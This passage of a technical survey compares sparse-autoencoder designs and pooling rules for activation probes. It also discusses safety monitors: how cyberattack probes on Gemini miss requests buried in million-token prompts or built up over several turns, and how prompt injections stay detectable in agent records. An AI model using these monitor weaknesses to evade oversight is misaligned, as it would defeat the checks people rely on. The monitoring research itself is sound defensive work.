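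One practical test used pairs of answers in which human raters had chosen the less harmful one. The Temporal SAE's features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected answers, as expected, but so were its features for "legal and formal language" and for transition words. The latter two turned out to reflect answer length. In the first 1,000 pairs, rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38, because raters often preferred a short irrelevant reply to a long harmful one. The Matryoshka SAE's list for the same data included a feature for "specific bicycle components".

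High-level features also worked better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's vectors as it generates text. Across 30 features, they gave a better trade-off between intended content and coherence, as judged by Llama 3.3 70B. Bhalla and colleagues sensibly suggest that this is because steering adds the same direction at every token, and the high-level features were already trained to be active at consecutive tokens.

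### Whether the high-level features last longer

It is less clear that individual high-level features stay active longer than others. Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness by dividing each feature's largest jump in strength between adjacent tokens by the change in the vector between those tokens, so a lower score means a smoother feature. On Gemma, the high-level group scored 0.10 and the low-level group 0.15, and Luo and colleagues got the same figures when they trained their own Temporal SAE. On Pythia, the results conflict. Bhalla and colleagues report 0.09 for the high-level group and 0.17 for the low-level group, while Luo and colleagues found 0.18 and 0.11, which means the high-level features were less smooth in their version. Luo and colleagues' own persistence measure didn't clearly separate the two groups either.

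*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes an outside test of Temporal SAEs on GPT-OSS-20B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. On one sample of the model's reasoning, the Temporal SAE's most active high-level feature changed at 63% of tokens, compared with 58% for an ordinary SAE. When the high-level codes were clustered into groups of similar tokens, runs of tokens in the same group averaged 4.6 tokens, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 for other baselines. But the changes between groups didn't line up with phases of the reasoning. One sample is very little evidence, and the paper promotes a competing method, which averaged 7.3 tokens.

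The design allows this result because the neighbour term compares whole lists of features without requiring any particular feature to persist. For example, if two features have strengths 1.0 and 0.9 at one token, and 0.9 and 1.0 at the next, the lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99, yet the most active feature has changed. Someone who follows a single feature along a text would see more flicker than they would expect from the training loss. This matters for work such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which uses Temporal SAEs to track reasoning features during a model's reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reasoning unfolds over many tokens.

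The same kind of loss brought only small gains on video models, where neighbouring frames take the place of neighbouring tokens. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it raised a probe's accuracy from 19.1 to 20.2 percent, and from 21.9 to 22.8 percent in a run with 20,000 clips. Weighting the loss heavily made features more consistent over time but worsened the reconstruction.

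### Separating what context supplies from what is new

Lubana and colleagues go further than Bhalla and colleagues and let the encoder use earlier tokens. Their Temporal Feature Analysis describes each vector as the sum of a predictable part and a new part, both built from the same dictionary:

$$x_p \approx D\,z_p^{\text{pred}} + D\,z_p^{\text{new}}$$

The predictable part comes first. A single attention layer uses the current vector as its query and the earlier vectors as keys and values, and mixes the earlier codes into $z_p^{\text{pred}}$. The method then subtracts $D z_p^{\text{pred}}$ from the current vector, and an ordinary SAE encodes the remainder as $z_p^{\text{new}}$. Training minimizes

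$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\Big(\|x_p - D(z_p^{\text{pred}}+z_p^{\text{new}})\|^2 + \lambda R(z_p^{\text{new}})\Big)$$

The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, so the predictable part can use any number of features. The assumption that tokens are independent is also now limited to the new part. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this narrower assumption may be wrong, since one surprise in a text can lead to another.

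Calling the first part "predictable" slightly overstates the case. The query comes from the current vector, so the method already has access to the current token when selecting information from earlier ones. It measures how much of the vector earlier tokens can supply, which is easier than forecasting the vector from them. When Lubana and colleagues trained a version with the predictable part alone, it explained only 29 to 40 percent of the variance.

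In the full method, the predictable part makes up 74 to 80 percent of the reconstruction by vector length, but on its own explains only 11 to 17 percent of the variance. The new part explains 64 to 66 percent. A constant component adds no variance, so much of the predictable part probably hardly changes from token to token.

The earlier comparison with the slow and fast halves of a story's activations also shows whether the two parts of the code have different functions. Lubana and colleagues separated the halves with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a sequence as a sum of slow and fast waves. A perfect match in this comparison would score 1.

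| Code | Match with slow half | Match with fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The separation works as intended, but it is weaker evidence of how much ordinary SAEs lose, because an ordinary SAE has a single list of features for both halves and could hardly match either closely. A better control would be an ordinary SAE with its features averaged over recent tokens.

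### Stories, misleading sentences and graphs

Lubana and colleagues then tested whether the predictable part reflects the structure of a text. They had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear boundaries between events and compared the codes of every pair of tokens in a story. The predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events. Ordinary SAE codes, like the new part, showed little similarity between most pairs, and clustering them tended to group tokens by word, putting the different occurrences of "and" together, for example.

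Two tokens in the same event are usually close together, so any code that changes slowly would score fairly well on this measure, even if it didn't track events. The similarity maps are more persuasive than the averages because they show blocks whose edges seem to fall at event boundaries, with smaller blocks inside them for smaller events. A code that only changed slowly would produce a smooth band instead.

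The next experiment used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to misread the grammar. In "The old man the boat", "old" is a noun and "man" is a verb, so the sentence means that old people crew the boat. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences, and the researchers made an unambiguous control for each, such as "The sailors man the boat". They then measured how similar the average codes of the subject, verb and object were to one another. In the predictable part, these similarities were nearly the same for both kinds of sentence, while in ordinary SAEs they differed a lot.

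Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part captures the correct reading, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the stories. A language model processes text from left to right, so its vectors for "The old man" are identical whether the next words are "the boat" or "sat down". No code for those three words can show which reading the model eventually reaches. A code that changed little from word to word would also give similar results for both kinds of sentence. The experiment does show that ordinary SAE codes depend heavily on each word's usual grammatical role.

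In a third experiment, the researchers assigned familiar words, such as "apple" and "car", to the points of a small graph and recorded the words they reached on a random walk of 500 steps along its edges. After reading enough of the walk, Gemma 2 2B started to predict neighbouring words on the graph, though it can't have learned this arbitrary arrangement in training. A two-dimensional projection showed the graph clearly for the predictable codes but only in part for ordinary SAE codes.

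They then replaced the last token's place in that projection with the place of a different word, to see whether the model would predict that word's neighbours instead. This worked for 4 of the 9 words when they used the predictable part, and for none when they used the other codes. So the predictable part had isolated something the model uses, at least some of the time. The paper doesn't explain why the edit worked for those 4 words but failed for the other 5.

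The method, which Lubana and colleagues trained on the base version of Gemma, also carried over to 1,000 conversations run through the chat version. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and arranged tokens roughly in the order they appeared. Ordinary SAE codes did neither cleanly.

### The cost of the attention layer

Temporal Feature Analysis uses many more parameters than an ordinary SAE because its attention layer works on lists of features instead of the model's own, much shorter vectors. With 16,384 features, the layer's four square matrices contain about 1.07 billion parameters, while an entire ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 75.5 million. Lubana and colleagues report that a narrower attention layer reconstructs about as well, so the method may not need all of these parameters.

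Luo and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis and several other SAEs on the same half a billion tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62 percent of the variance on Gemma, compared with 73 percent for the best ordinary SAE, and 91 percent on Pythia, compared with 94. This conflicts with the original finding by Lubana and colleagues that the two reconstruct about equally well. But they had trained on a billion tokens, and a layer with a billion parameters probably needs the extra data, so both results may be right for the amount of training data used.

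Reading the output is a bigger problem, because the combined code has about 2,700 non-zero entries per token on Pythia and 3,700 on Gemma. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest, the share of variance explained fell to 24 and 29 percent. Nobody can read thousands of entries for every token, which is presumably why most of the results above come from similarity maps and not from named features. An auditor could use the method to see where the subject of a text changes, but would need another method to identify the subject.

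Training can also go wrong because the two parts compete to explain the same vector. In some runs, the new part suddenly took over and left the predictable part useless. This was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama 3.1 8B until Lubana and colleagues changed the sparsity rule from a fixed number of features per token to an average number over the batch. At layer 26 of Llama's 32 layers, the new part still explained most of the signal. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context the model no longer needs for the next word, in which case ordinary SAEs may be the better choice there.

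### Giving each feature its own rate of decay

Both designs so far decide in advance which part of the code should change slowly. Luo and colleagues let training decide it for each feature. Their Persistent SAE first computes a strength $a_j(p)$ for feature $j$ from the current vector, as an ordinary SAE would. It then updates a running value, the feature's state:

$$h_j(p) = \lambda_j\, h_j(p-1) + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j(p)$$

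The decoder reconstructs the vector from the states, $\hat{x}_p = D\,h(p) + b$. The SAE learns each coefficient $\lambda_j$, which lies between 0 and 0.999, along with its other parameters. If carrying a feature forward improves later reconstructions, training raises its coefficient. The coefficients add only 16,384 parameters, one for each feature.

Suppose a feature stops being active. Its state then shrinks by a factor of $\lambda_j$ at every token, and it halves in

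$$\frac{\log 0.5}{\log \lambda_j}$$

tokens. At 0.9 that is about 7 tokens, and at 0.999 about 693. The state also builds up slowly. If a feature with a coefficient of 0.9 becomes active at a steady strength of 1, its state is 0.1 at the first token, 0.52 at the seventh and 0.88 at the twentieth. With a coefficient of 0.999, it would reach only 0.23 by the end of a 256-token training sequence.

The coefficients that training actually produces are mostly far lower.

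| Feature | Coefficient | Tokens for the state to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Median, Pythia 160M | 0.13 | 0.3 |
| 95th percentile, Pythia 160M | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| 95th percentile, Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| A cosmology feature among the slowest 1 percent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 8 |
| Highest value allowed | 0.999 | 693 |

On the smaller Pythia model, at least 95 percent of features lose more than half of their state by the next token. A Persistent SAE is therefore close to an ordinary SAE with a small number of slow features added. Five different starting values for the coefficients all led to medians between 0.134 and 0.142, so the pattern doesn't seem to be an accident of training. Larger models had somewhat slower features. The median rose from 0.125 on Pythia 160M to 0.338 on Pythia 12B, but even at 0.338 a feature's state halves in less than one token.

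This fast decay can be consistent with the earlier finding that the signal along a feature's direction stays raised for hundreds of tokens. If the signal is present in each new vector, the encoder can detect it there again, and a high coefficient would only delay the response to new text. For example, the cosmology feature has a coefficient of 0.92, so only about 0.02 percent of its state would remain after 100 tokens in which the encoder added nothing to it. It can therefore track a long discussion of cosmology only by activating repeatedly.

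### What the slow features contain

Luo and colleagues tested the slow features the same way as ordinary SAEs, using a probe to identify the current subject in joined exam passages. On Gemma, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80 with the slowest 1 percent of features (164 features), 0.56 with a random 1 percent, and 0.83 with the whole dictionary. Picking the slowest features worked nearly as well as using the subject labels to pick features, which matters to someone who doesn't know in advance what to look for.

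A random 1 percent of an ordinary SAE's features scored 0.52. Comparing a random sample with a ranked one makes the new design look better than it should. For a better control, Luo and colleagues took a trained ordinary SAE and then learned a decay coefficient for each of its features. The slowest 1 percent of those features scored 0.55. So slow features that contain the subject appear only when the features and their coefficients are learned together.

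If only the subject matters, the crude running average over all of an ordinary SAE's features still does better, at 0.91. A Persistent SAE is somewhat less accurate on the subject but still reconstructs individual tokens well.

The Temporal SAE did worse on these tests. Its high-level group contained less information about the subject than an equal number of slow features. Luo and colleagues also joined four sentences, each on a different subject, and measured how much more similar the codes were within a subject than across subjects. The gap was 0.57 for the states of the slow features and 0.14 for the Temporal SAE's high-level features, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single example.

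For the slow features' strengths before averaging, the gap on that example was only 0.03. The strengths fluctuate from token to token like those of other features, and only the states, which are their running averages, are steady. On Gemma, the strengths scored 0.26 for smoothness (lower is smoother), worse than the 0.14 to 0.15 of ordinary SAEs, while the states scored 0.03. The slow features were also active at punctuation and conjunctions more often than the frequency of those tokens would predict, so an analysis that skips them would miss much of the slow features' activity.

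This flicker makes slow features harder to name. Researchers often score a feature by having a language model write a description of it from examples, then checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Fast features scored 0.89 on Gemma and 0.93 on Pythia, while slow ones scored 0.79 on Gemma and 0.84 on Pythia. Fast features tended to match a particular string, such as "all of" or a database command, while slow ones covered subjects such as ethnic conflict or climate. The test used the flickering strengths, not the states, so a description such as "cosmology" could be right about the passage and still fail to predict which words in it activate the feature.

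Groups of features also seem to carry more information about the subject than single features do. For each feature, Luo and colleagues found the eight others that were most often active near it. They then followed a passage with a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. The eight features were more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The original feature showed a smaller difference. Even with this design, someone who looks at one feature at a time could miss part of what the SAE has captured.

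### Results under the same training budget

Only Luo and colleagues have trained three of the designs on the same data. The scores for automatic explanation here cover each SAE's whole dictionary, except for Temporal Feature Analysis, whose score covers only its new part.

| Design | Variance explained (Pythia, Gemma) | Explanation score (Pythia, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE (BatchTopK) | 0.94, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.87 |
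| Temporal SAE | 0.93, 0.70 | 0.87, 0.85 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.91, 0.62 | 0.74, 0.78 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.93, 0.73 | 0.86, 0.85 |

None of the newer designs beats the ordinary SAE on these standard measures. The evidence for them comes from tests of slow information, in which the testers' own design has usually won. The Persistent SAE also has a small advantage because its encoder activates about 22 features per token, compared with 19 or 20 for the others. Its decoder draws on more than 500 non-zero states on Gemma, but this doesn't matter much, because it still explains 72 percent of the variance with only the 40 largest states.

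Most of the detailed results come from Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, which are much smaller than the models that companies audit. Larger models seem to have slower features, so persistence might matter more in them, but the only evidence for this trend so far is the learned coefficients. Luo and colleagues didn't repeat the subject tests on the larger models.

### One feature for several tokens

The three designs above still give each feature a single direction, which stands for the same thing wherever it appears. A crosscoder instead gives a feature several directions. Earlier crosscoders used one for each layer of a model, and *Crosscoding Through Time* applies the idea to token positions. In the general form of a crosscoder, with a window of $L$ positions starting at $p$, a single sparse code $z$ has to account for every vector in the window:

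$$z = f\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{L-1} E_k\, x_{p+k}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_{p+k} = D_k\, z$$

Here $E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder for position $k$ in the window, and the loss sums the squared errors over all $L$ positions. A topic that runs through five tokens now needs only one active feature, whereas an ordinary SAE would have to activate a feature five times. The sparsity limit therefore favours features that explain several tokens together.

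A crosscoder can also represent order. One feature could stand for "not" followed by "good", and another for "good" followed by "not". An ordinary SAE could tell these apart only if attention had already combined the two words in one vector. Because the encoder adds up evidence from every position in the window, it might even detect a plan spread across several tokens, if the plan fits inside the window. But the same phrase can start at any position in the window, and the crosscoder may need a separate feature for each.

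*Crosscoding Through Time* also introduces TempBench, a set of two synthetic and four real-world tasks for comparing such designs. Temporal crosscoders performed best on both synthetic tasks and two of the real-world ones, but were outperformed on the other two.

Temporal crosscoders were 40 percent more likely than ordinary SAEs to detect backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step. They were also 15 percent more effective at making a model backtrack. A tool that covers several tokens suits backtracking because backtracking is a change from one step to the next.

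A change of course also tends to come with words such as "wait". Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few typical tokens into ordinary text was enough to activate many supposed reasoning features. A crosscoder could likewise score well by recognizing stock phrases a few tokens long. The steering result doesn't rule this out, because a feature that merely makes a model write "wait" may well lead it to change course. A more informative test would remove those phrases from the reasoning and check whether the crosscoder still detects the change.

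## What averaging over tokens keeps and loses in probes and sparse autoencoders

Persistent SAEs and crosscoders still give a separate reading for every token or short window. People usually want one answer for a whole prompt or reply, such as whether it is a request for help with a cyberattack, so they have to pool the readings. The simplest way is to average them.

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so for any reordering $\pi$ of the positions

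$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T} x_{\pi(p)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T} x_p$$

Averaging discards the order of the vectors, so it keeps information about word order only to the extent that individual vectors encode it. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" can still have different averages, because attention produces different vectors when the words are reordered. The vector at the last word, for example, may contain information about who bit whom.

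### A few strong tokens or many weak ones

Suppose a probe scores every token in two texts of 1,000 tokens each. In the first text, five tokens score 4 and the rest score 0, so the mean is 0.02 and the maximum is 4. In the second, every token scores 0.1, so the mean and the maximum are both 0.1. Averaging ranks the second text higher, while taking the maximum ranks the first higher. Either ranking could be right. The first text might be an otherwise harmless document with one dangerous sentence, and the second a conversation that is slightly threatening throughout.

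Noise makes the choice harder. Suppose each score also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 1,000 tokens, the mean then varies by only about 0.03, so the second text's mean of 0.1 is detectable and the first text's 0.02 isn't. The largest of 1,000 purely random scores is typically about 3.2. The first text's maximum would be clearly higher, at about 5.2, but the second's would be only about 3.3. In a million tokens, however, the largest purely random score is typically about 4.9. So in a longer text, a few high scores raise the mean less, and the maximum is more likely to cause a false alarm.

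### The common pooling rules

In the table, $s_p = w \cdot x_p$ is a linear probe's score at position $p$.

| Rule | Score for the whole text | Changes if the vectors are reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_T$ | yes, if a different vector comes last |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_p s_p$ | no |
| Maximum | $\max_p s_p$ | no |
| Softmax | $\sum_p e^{s_p/\phi}\, s_p \,/\, \sum_p e^{s_p/\phi}$ | no |
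| Attention | $\sum_p e^{q\cdot x_p}\,(v\cdot x_p) \,/\, \sum_p e^{q\cdot x_p}$ | no |
| Rolling mean | largest mean over any $n$ consecutive tokens | yes |
| Moving average | $\max_p m_p$, where $m_p = \alpha s_p + (1-\alpha)\, m_{p-1}$ | yes |

Softmax pooling gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. It approaches the maximum when $\phi$ is small and the mean when $\phi$ is large. Attention pooling learns two directions, $q$ and $v$. The first determines each token's weight, and the second determines the value it contributes. Attention pooling does not use token positions, because the weights depend only on the token vectors.

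The last two rules can score a burst differently from scattered signals. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a moving average reaches 3.9 if the five tokens that score 4 are consecutive, but only 2 if they are far apart. The mean and the maximum are the same in both cases.

### Conflicting results on short texts

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared all of these rules except the moving average. Their probes used vectors from Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations where the model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or financial advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets.

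Attention, softmax and mean pooling performed best, and about equally well. The two rules that take a maximum came close to these three only on a set of medical dialogues, and using the last token did consistently poorly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, but that a few specific words may determine them in the medical dialogues.

The attention probe would be less useful as the only safeguard than its average AUC of 0.916 suggests. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones. The best language model given the same task caught 55 percent.

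Unrelated text can dilute a signal even in a short prompt. The probe's score fell when a request for instructions on harassing people followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. A probe can also learn to give too much weight to the wrong words. In one prompt, "jammer" contributed strongly towards a high-stakes classification, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

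Other studies rank the rules differently. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes in 20 domains and found that the last token worked best, with an average AUC of 0.952. The mean over the response scored 0.932, the maximum 0.885 and the mean over all tokens 0.853. None of the texts had more than 512 tokens. Much of the drop for the mean over all tokens seems to come from including the prompt, whose vectors can't depend on the response that follows.

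*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that the maximum detected hallucinations better than the mean for all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The average gains on question-answering benchmarks were 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points of AUC. This makes sense if one invented name or date is enough to make an answer false. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. Its maximum differs slightly from the one in the table because the study takes the largest value of each signal across tokens before applying the probe.

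*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. To isolate the effect of pooling, it keeps the texts, layers and probe construction the same across rules. The best rule, which pools over windows, had an average AUC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. Its lead was 0.042 to 0.113 on six concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity and frustration. The method for constructing the probe's direction mattered more, with a difference of about 0.15. Agarwal chose each model's layer by how well mean pooling worked there, which could favour averages, but the ranking was nearly the same at the other layers.

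Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how they fit their probes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then applied them to every token and took the maximum. The maximum did worse than the last token alone in all six cases, by up to 0.10. As the paper points out, the result shows that a direction fitted at one position may not work at others, and a direction fitted on all tokens might have done better.

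In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), learned attention did consistently worse than a plain mean over tokens on two safety datasets. An attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them, and it has little to learn from when positive examples are rare. But balancing the training data didn't close the gap, so rarity can't be the full explanation.

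### Prompts of up to a million tokens

Mean pooling works well in several of these studies but fails badly on long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by surrounding a short request with entire code repositories.

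| Pooling rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Maximum for each head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

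The fourth rule, MultiMax, learns several scoring directions, called heads, and adds up the largest score from each. It finds nearly every long attack but also flags many harmless prompts. With 20 heads, it missed no long attacks but flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts.

Attention pooling fails on long prompts because its weights must add up to one. Suppose a request has 20 important tokens, each with 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. The important tokens get 97 percent of the total weight among 80 ordinary tokens, but only 0.3 percent among a million. In Kramár and colleagues' figures, the attention probe missed most of the attacks in long prompts and flagged no harmless long prompts, which is the opposite of the overtriggering they describe at one point.

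These results also depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set using short prompts, with a heavy penalty for false alarms, and kept for the long ones. A separate threshold for long prompts might have detected some of the missed attacks, but a few dozen tokens hardly change the mean over a million tokens.

The windowed probe works much better because it averages only ten tokens at a time. A short request can fill a window no matter how long the rest of the prompt is, and averaging within the window makes a single odd token less likely to cause a false alarm. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

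The researchers also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having a language model rewrite them. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and both of the designs the researchers selected resembled MultiMax. But when training and test texts came from the same source, plain attention pooling did as well as any other method, with a median AUC of 0.983 compared with 0.979 for MultiMax. So attention pooling fails on long prompts because of the change in length, and a test on short texts would not reveal this failure.

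Attacks that build up over several turns were harder to detect. The windowed probe missed 26 percent of them and the mean missed 63 percent. The moving average missed 5 percent, but it flagged 75 percent of harmless conversations about security. A ten-token window can detect a gradual escalation only if the vectors in that window contain information about the earlier turns.

Length also matters for a probe that monitors a model as it reasons. The score at token $n$ moves the running mean by $1/n$ of the difference between them. If the mean is 0, a score of 4 raises it by 0.4 at token 10 and by 0.004 at token 1,000. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) notes this loss of sensitivity and instead treats the scores as a time series, measuring their trend, where they peak and how long they stay high, all of which an average loses.

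### Detecting a prompt injection after it has passed

An auditor may also need to know about something dangerous that appeared earlier in a text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, and the agent may act on them hundreds of tokens later.

Luo and colleagues tested how long such an attack remains detectable in SAE features. They used records of an agent based on Llama 3.3 70B doing banking, travel and office tasks, where an untrusted passage contained either an injection or harmless text. They ran these records through Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model acting as a monitor, and trained a linear probe at the last token of the untrusted passage. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, at positions up to 350 tokens later.

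Ordinary SAEs and the fast features of a Persistent SAE gave the clearest signal at the end of the passage. Further on, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features lost less accuracy.

The stored state of most slow features probably fades in far fewer than 350 tokens, as the cosmology feature's would, so these features have to activate again in the later text. Luo and colleagues likewise suggest that the signal comes partly from the stored state and partly from new activations.

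They also asked the monitor whether an injection had occurred, and shifted its activation vector at the end of the question along directions taken from each type of feature. The slow features had the largest and most consistent effect on its answer, while ordinary SAE features had small or negative effects. So both a probe and the monitor's own answer can depend on these directions.

The monitor was a separate model, so the study doesn't show that slow features affected the agent's own actions. Luo and colleagues used only failed attacks so that the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the agent's malicious actions. This is a sensible control, but it leaves out successful attacks, which matter most. The probe was also fixed, and a direction that works at one token may not fit later ones, so the probe's fall towards chance on ordinary SAE features doesn't prove that those features had lost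 the information. Retraining the probe at each distance would help to test this, as would comparing the slow features with a running average of ordinary SAE features.

### Averaging before the autoencoder

Averaging does badly in the tests on long prompts because the target is a short passage. It has an advantage when the target is a property of a whole reply, such as its subject or tone. Suppose each vector in a reply is the sum of a constant part and a part that varies with the token:

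$$x_p = c + r_p, \qquad \bar{x} = c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T} r_p$$

If the varying parts are independent and about as long as $c$, averaging over 100 tokens reduces them to a tenth of their length and leaves $c$ unchanged. Real tokens are not independent, so the reduction will usually be smaller.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use this effect to find features that describe a whole turn in a conversation. They average the vectors in a turn and train an ordinary SAE on the result:

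$$L = \|\bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x}))\|^2$$

A linear probe gives the same result whether we average the token vectors before scoring or average the scores afterwards, since $w \cdot \bar{x}$ is also the mean score. The order matters a lot for an SAE, however. For example, a topic might have a strength of 1 at each of 100 tokens, where each token also has its own details with a strength of 3. An SAE that can activate only a few features per token would use them for the details, and averaging its features afterwards would not recover the topic. If we average the vectors first, a detail that occurs at one token shrinks to 0.03, while the topic stays at 1 and becomes the strongest part.

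Der and colleagues trained their SAEs on chat transcripts, using vectors from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active. The table shows each SAE's error as a share of the vectors' squared length, so an output of all zeros would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
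| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested, equal halves | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Nested, a quarter for averages | 0.120 | 0.169 |
| Two separate SAEs | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged SAE is useless for single tokens, where it does worse than outputting zeros. The nested version handles both. It uses one dictionary and adds a second term to the ordinary loss, which requires the first $h$ features to reconstruct the average on their own:

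$$L = \sum_p \|x_p - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x_p))\|^2 + \alpha\, \|\bar{x} - \text{dec}_h(\text{enc}_h(\bar{x}))\|^2$$

The method in the last row of the table uses one SAE for the average and another for each token's difference from it. This separates the two kinds of information completely but gives larger errors, partly because the two SAEs share the budget of 128 features.

### Recognizing a wrong answer

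In one example, a reply stated that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE's top features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for confidently stating false mathematical facts. The nested SAE also had a feature for incorrect answers. The per-token SAE's top features covered digits and numerical reasoning, but not the error.

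The turn-averaged SAE may not have detected the error itself. Each vector depends only on the text up to its own position, so only the vectors at the last few tokens could encode that the reply had answered 95. The earlier vectors, which make up most of the average, could at most reflect a prediction of the answer. The feature may instead have responded to a type of puzzle that chatbots usually get wrong. Comparing this reply with one that gave the correct answer, 88, would help distinguish the two explanations.

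Der and colleagues chose this example by hand to illustrate the contrast, but they also compared the SAEs on 2,000 turns, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. They used Claude to describe every feature, then gave the judge the descriptions for a turn. When the judge had to pick that turn out of ten, it did best with the per-token SAE's features, pooled by their maximum. It chose correctly 95 percent of the time with these, compared with 74 percent with turn-averaged features.

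The result reversed when the judge had to decide which list described a turn more completely, since the rare details that make a turn easy to identify don't describe it well. Turn-averaged features won 88 percent of their comparisons overall and 80 percent of those against per-token features pooled by maximum.

The second test somewhat favours turn-averaged features, because the judge compared each list with a summary of 24 properties, such as tone, purpose and persona, and nearly all of these describe the turn as a whole. The result also depended on the judge's setup. When Der and colleagues wrote the start of the judge's answer, a common way to get output in a fixed format, turn-averaged features won only 49 percent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. Turn-averaged features still came first in a separate test that compared descriptions numerically, without a judge.

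Averaging also worked on much longer texts than the SAE had seen in training. On a 30,000-token research paper about rendering grass, the turn-averaged SAE had features for computer graphics, which the per-token SAE's top features did not cover. However, the researchers selected only this paper and one other document from about 50.

### Attribution graphs for whole turns

Averaging makes attribution graphs much smaller, because each node can represent a feature across a whole turn. With four layers and 128 features per layer, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens would give about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000. The weight of a link is the source feature's estimated effect on the target, averaged over the tokens in both turns.

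Der and colleagues used such a graph to study a 14-turn conversation that moved from refusals to compliance and then to repetitive nonsense. The full graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links. They pruned it automatically, then picked out a smaller graph by hand. The smaller graph linked a feature for repetitive text to one for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With per-token features, the links led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which don't explain much.

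A graph that is easier to understand may explain less of the computation. In 36,000 tests across three types of SAE, the researchers changed a source feature and measured the effect on its target. The predicted effects agreed with the measured ones for all three types, but least closely for turn-averaged features. Reconstruction errors also accounted for the largest share of the model's computation in the turn-averaged graphs and the smallest share in the nested SAE's graphs.

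The graphs also changed only slightly depending on which instruction mattered. Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of the total influence rose every time, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points with turn-averaged features. For a multiplication problem, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2 to 7.0 percent. Per-token features gave nearly the same results, so averaging had little effect on this signal.

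### Averaging over chunks and predicting the next one

A turn average still contains surface details that are common in the turn. *Beyond Token Scale* tests whether a different training target can remove them. Its SAEs take the average of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens as input. The Mean-Chunk design reconstructs that average, while Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk from the same document. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the first chunk's vectors can't contain anything copied from the second. A feature for a particular phrase helps Cross-Chunk's prediction only if the phrase appears in both chunks, while a feature for their shared subject nearly always helps.

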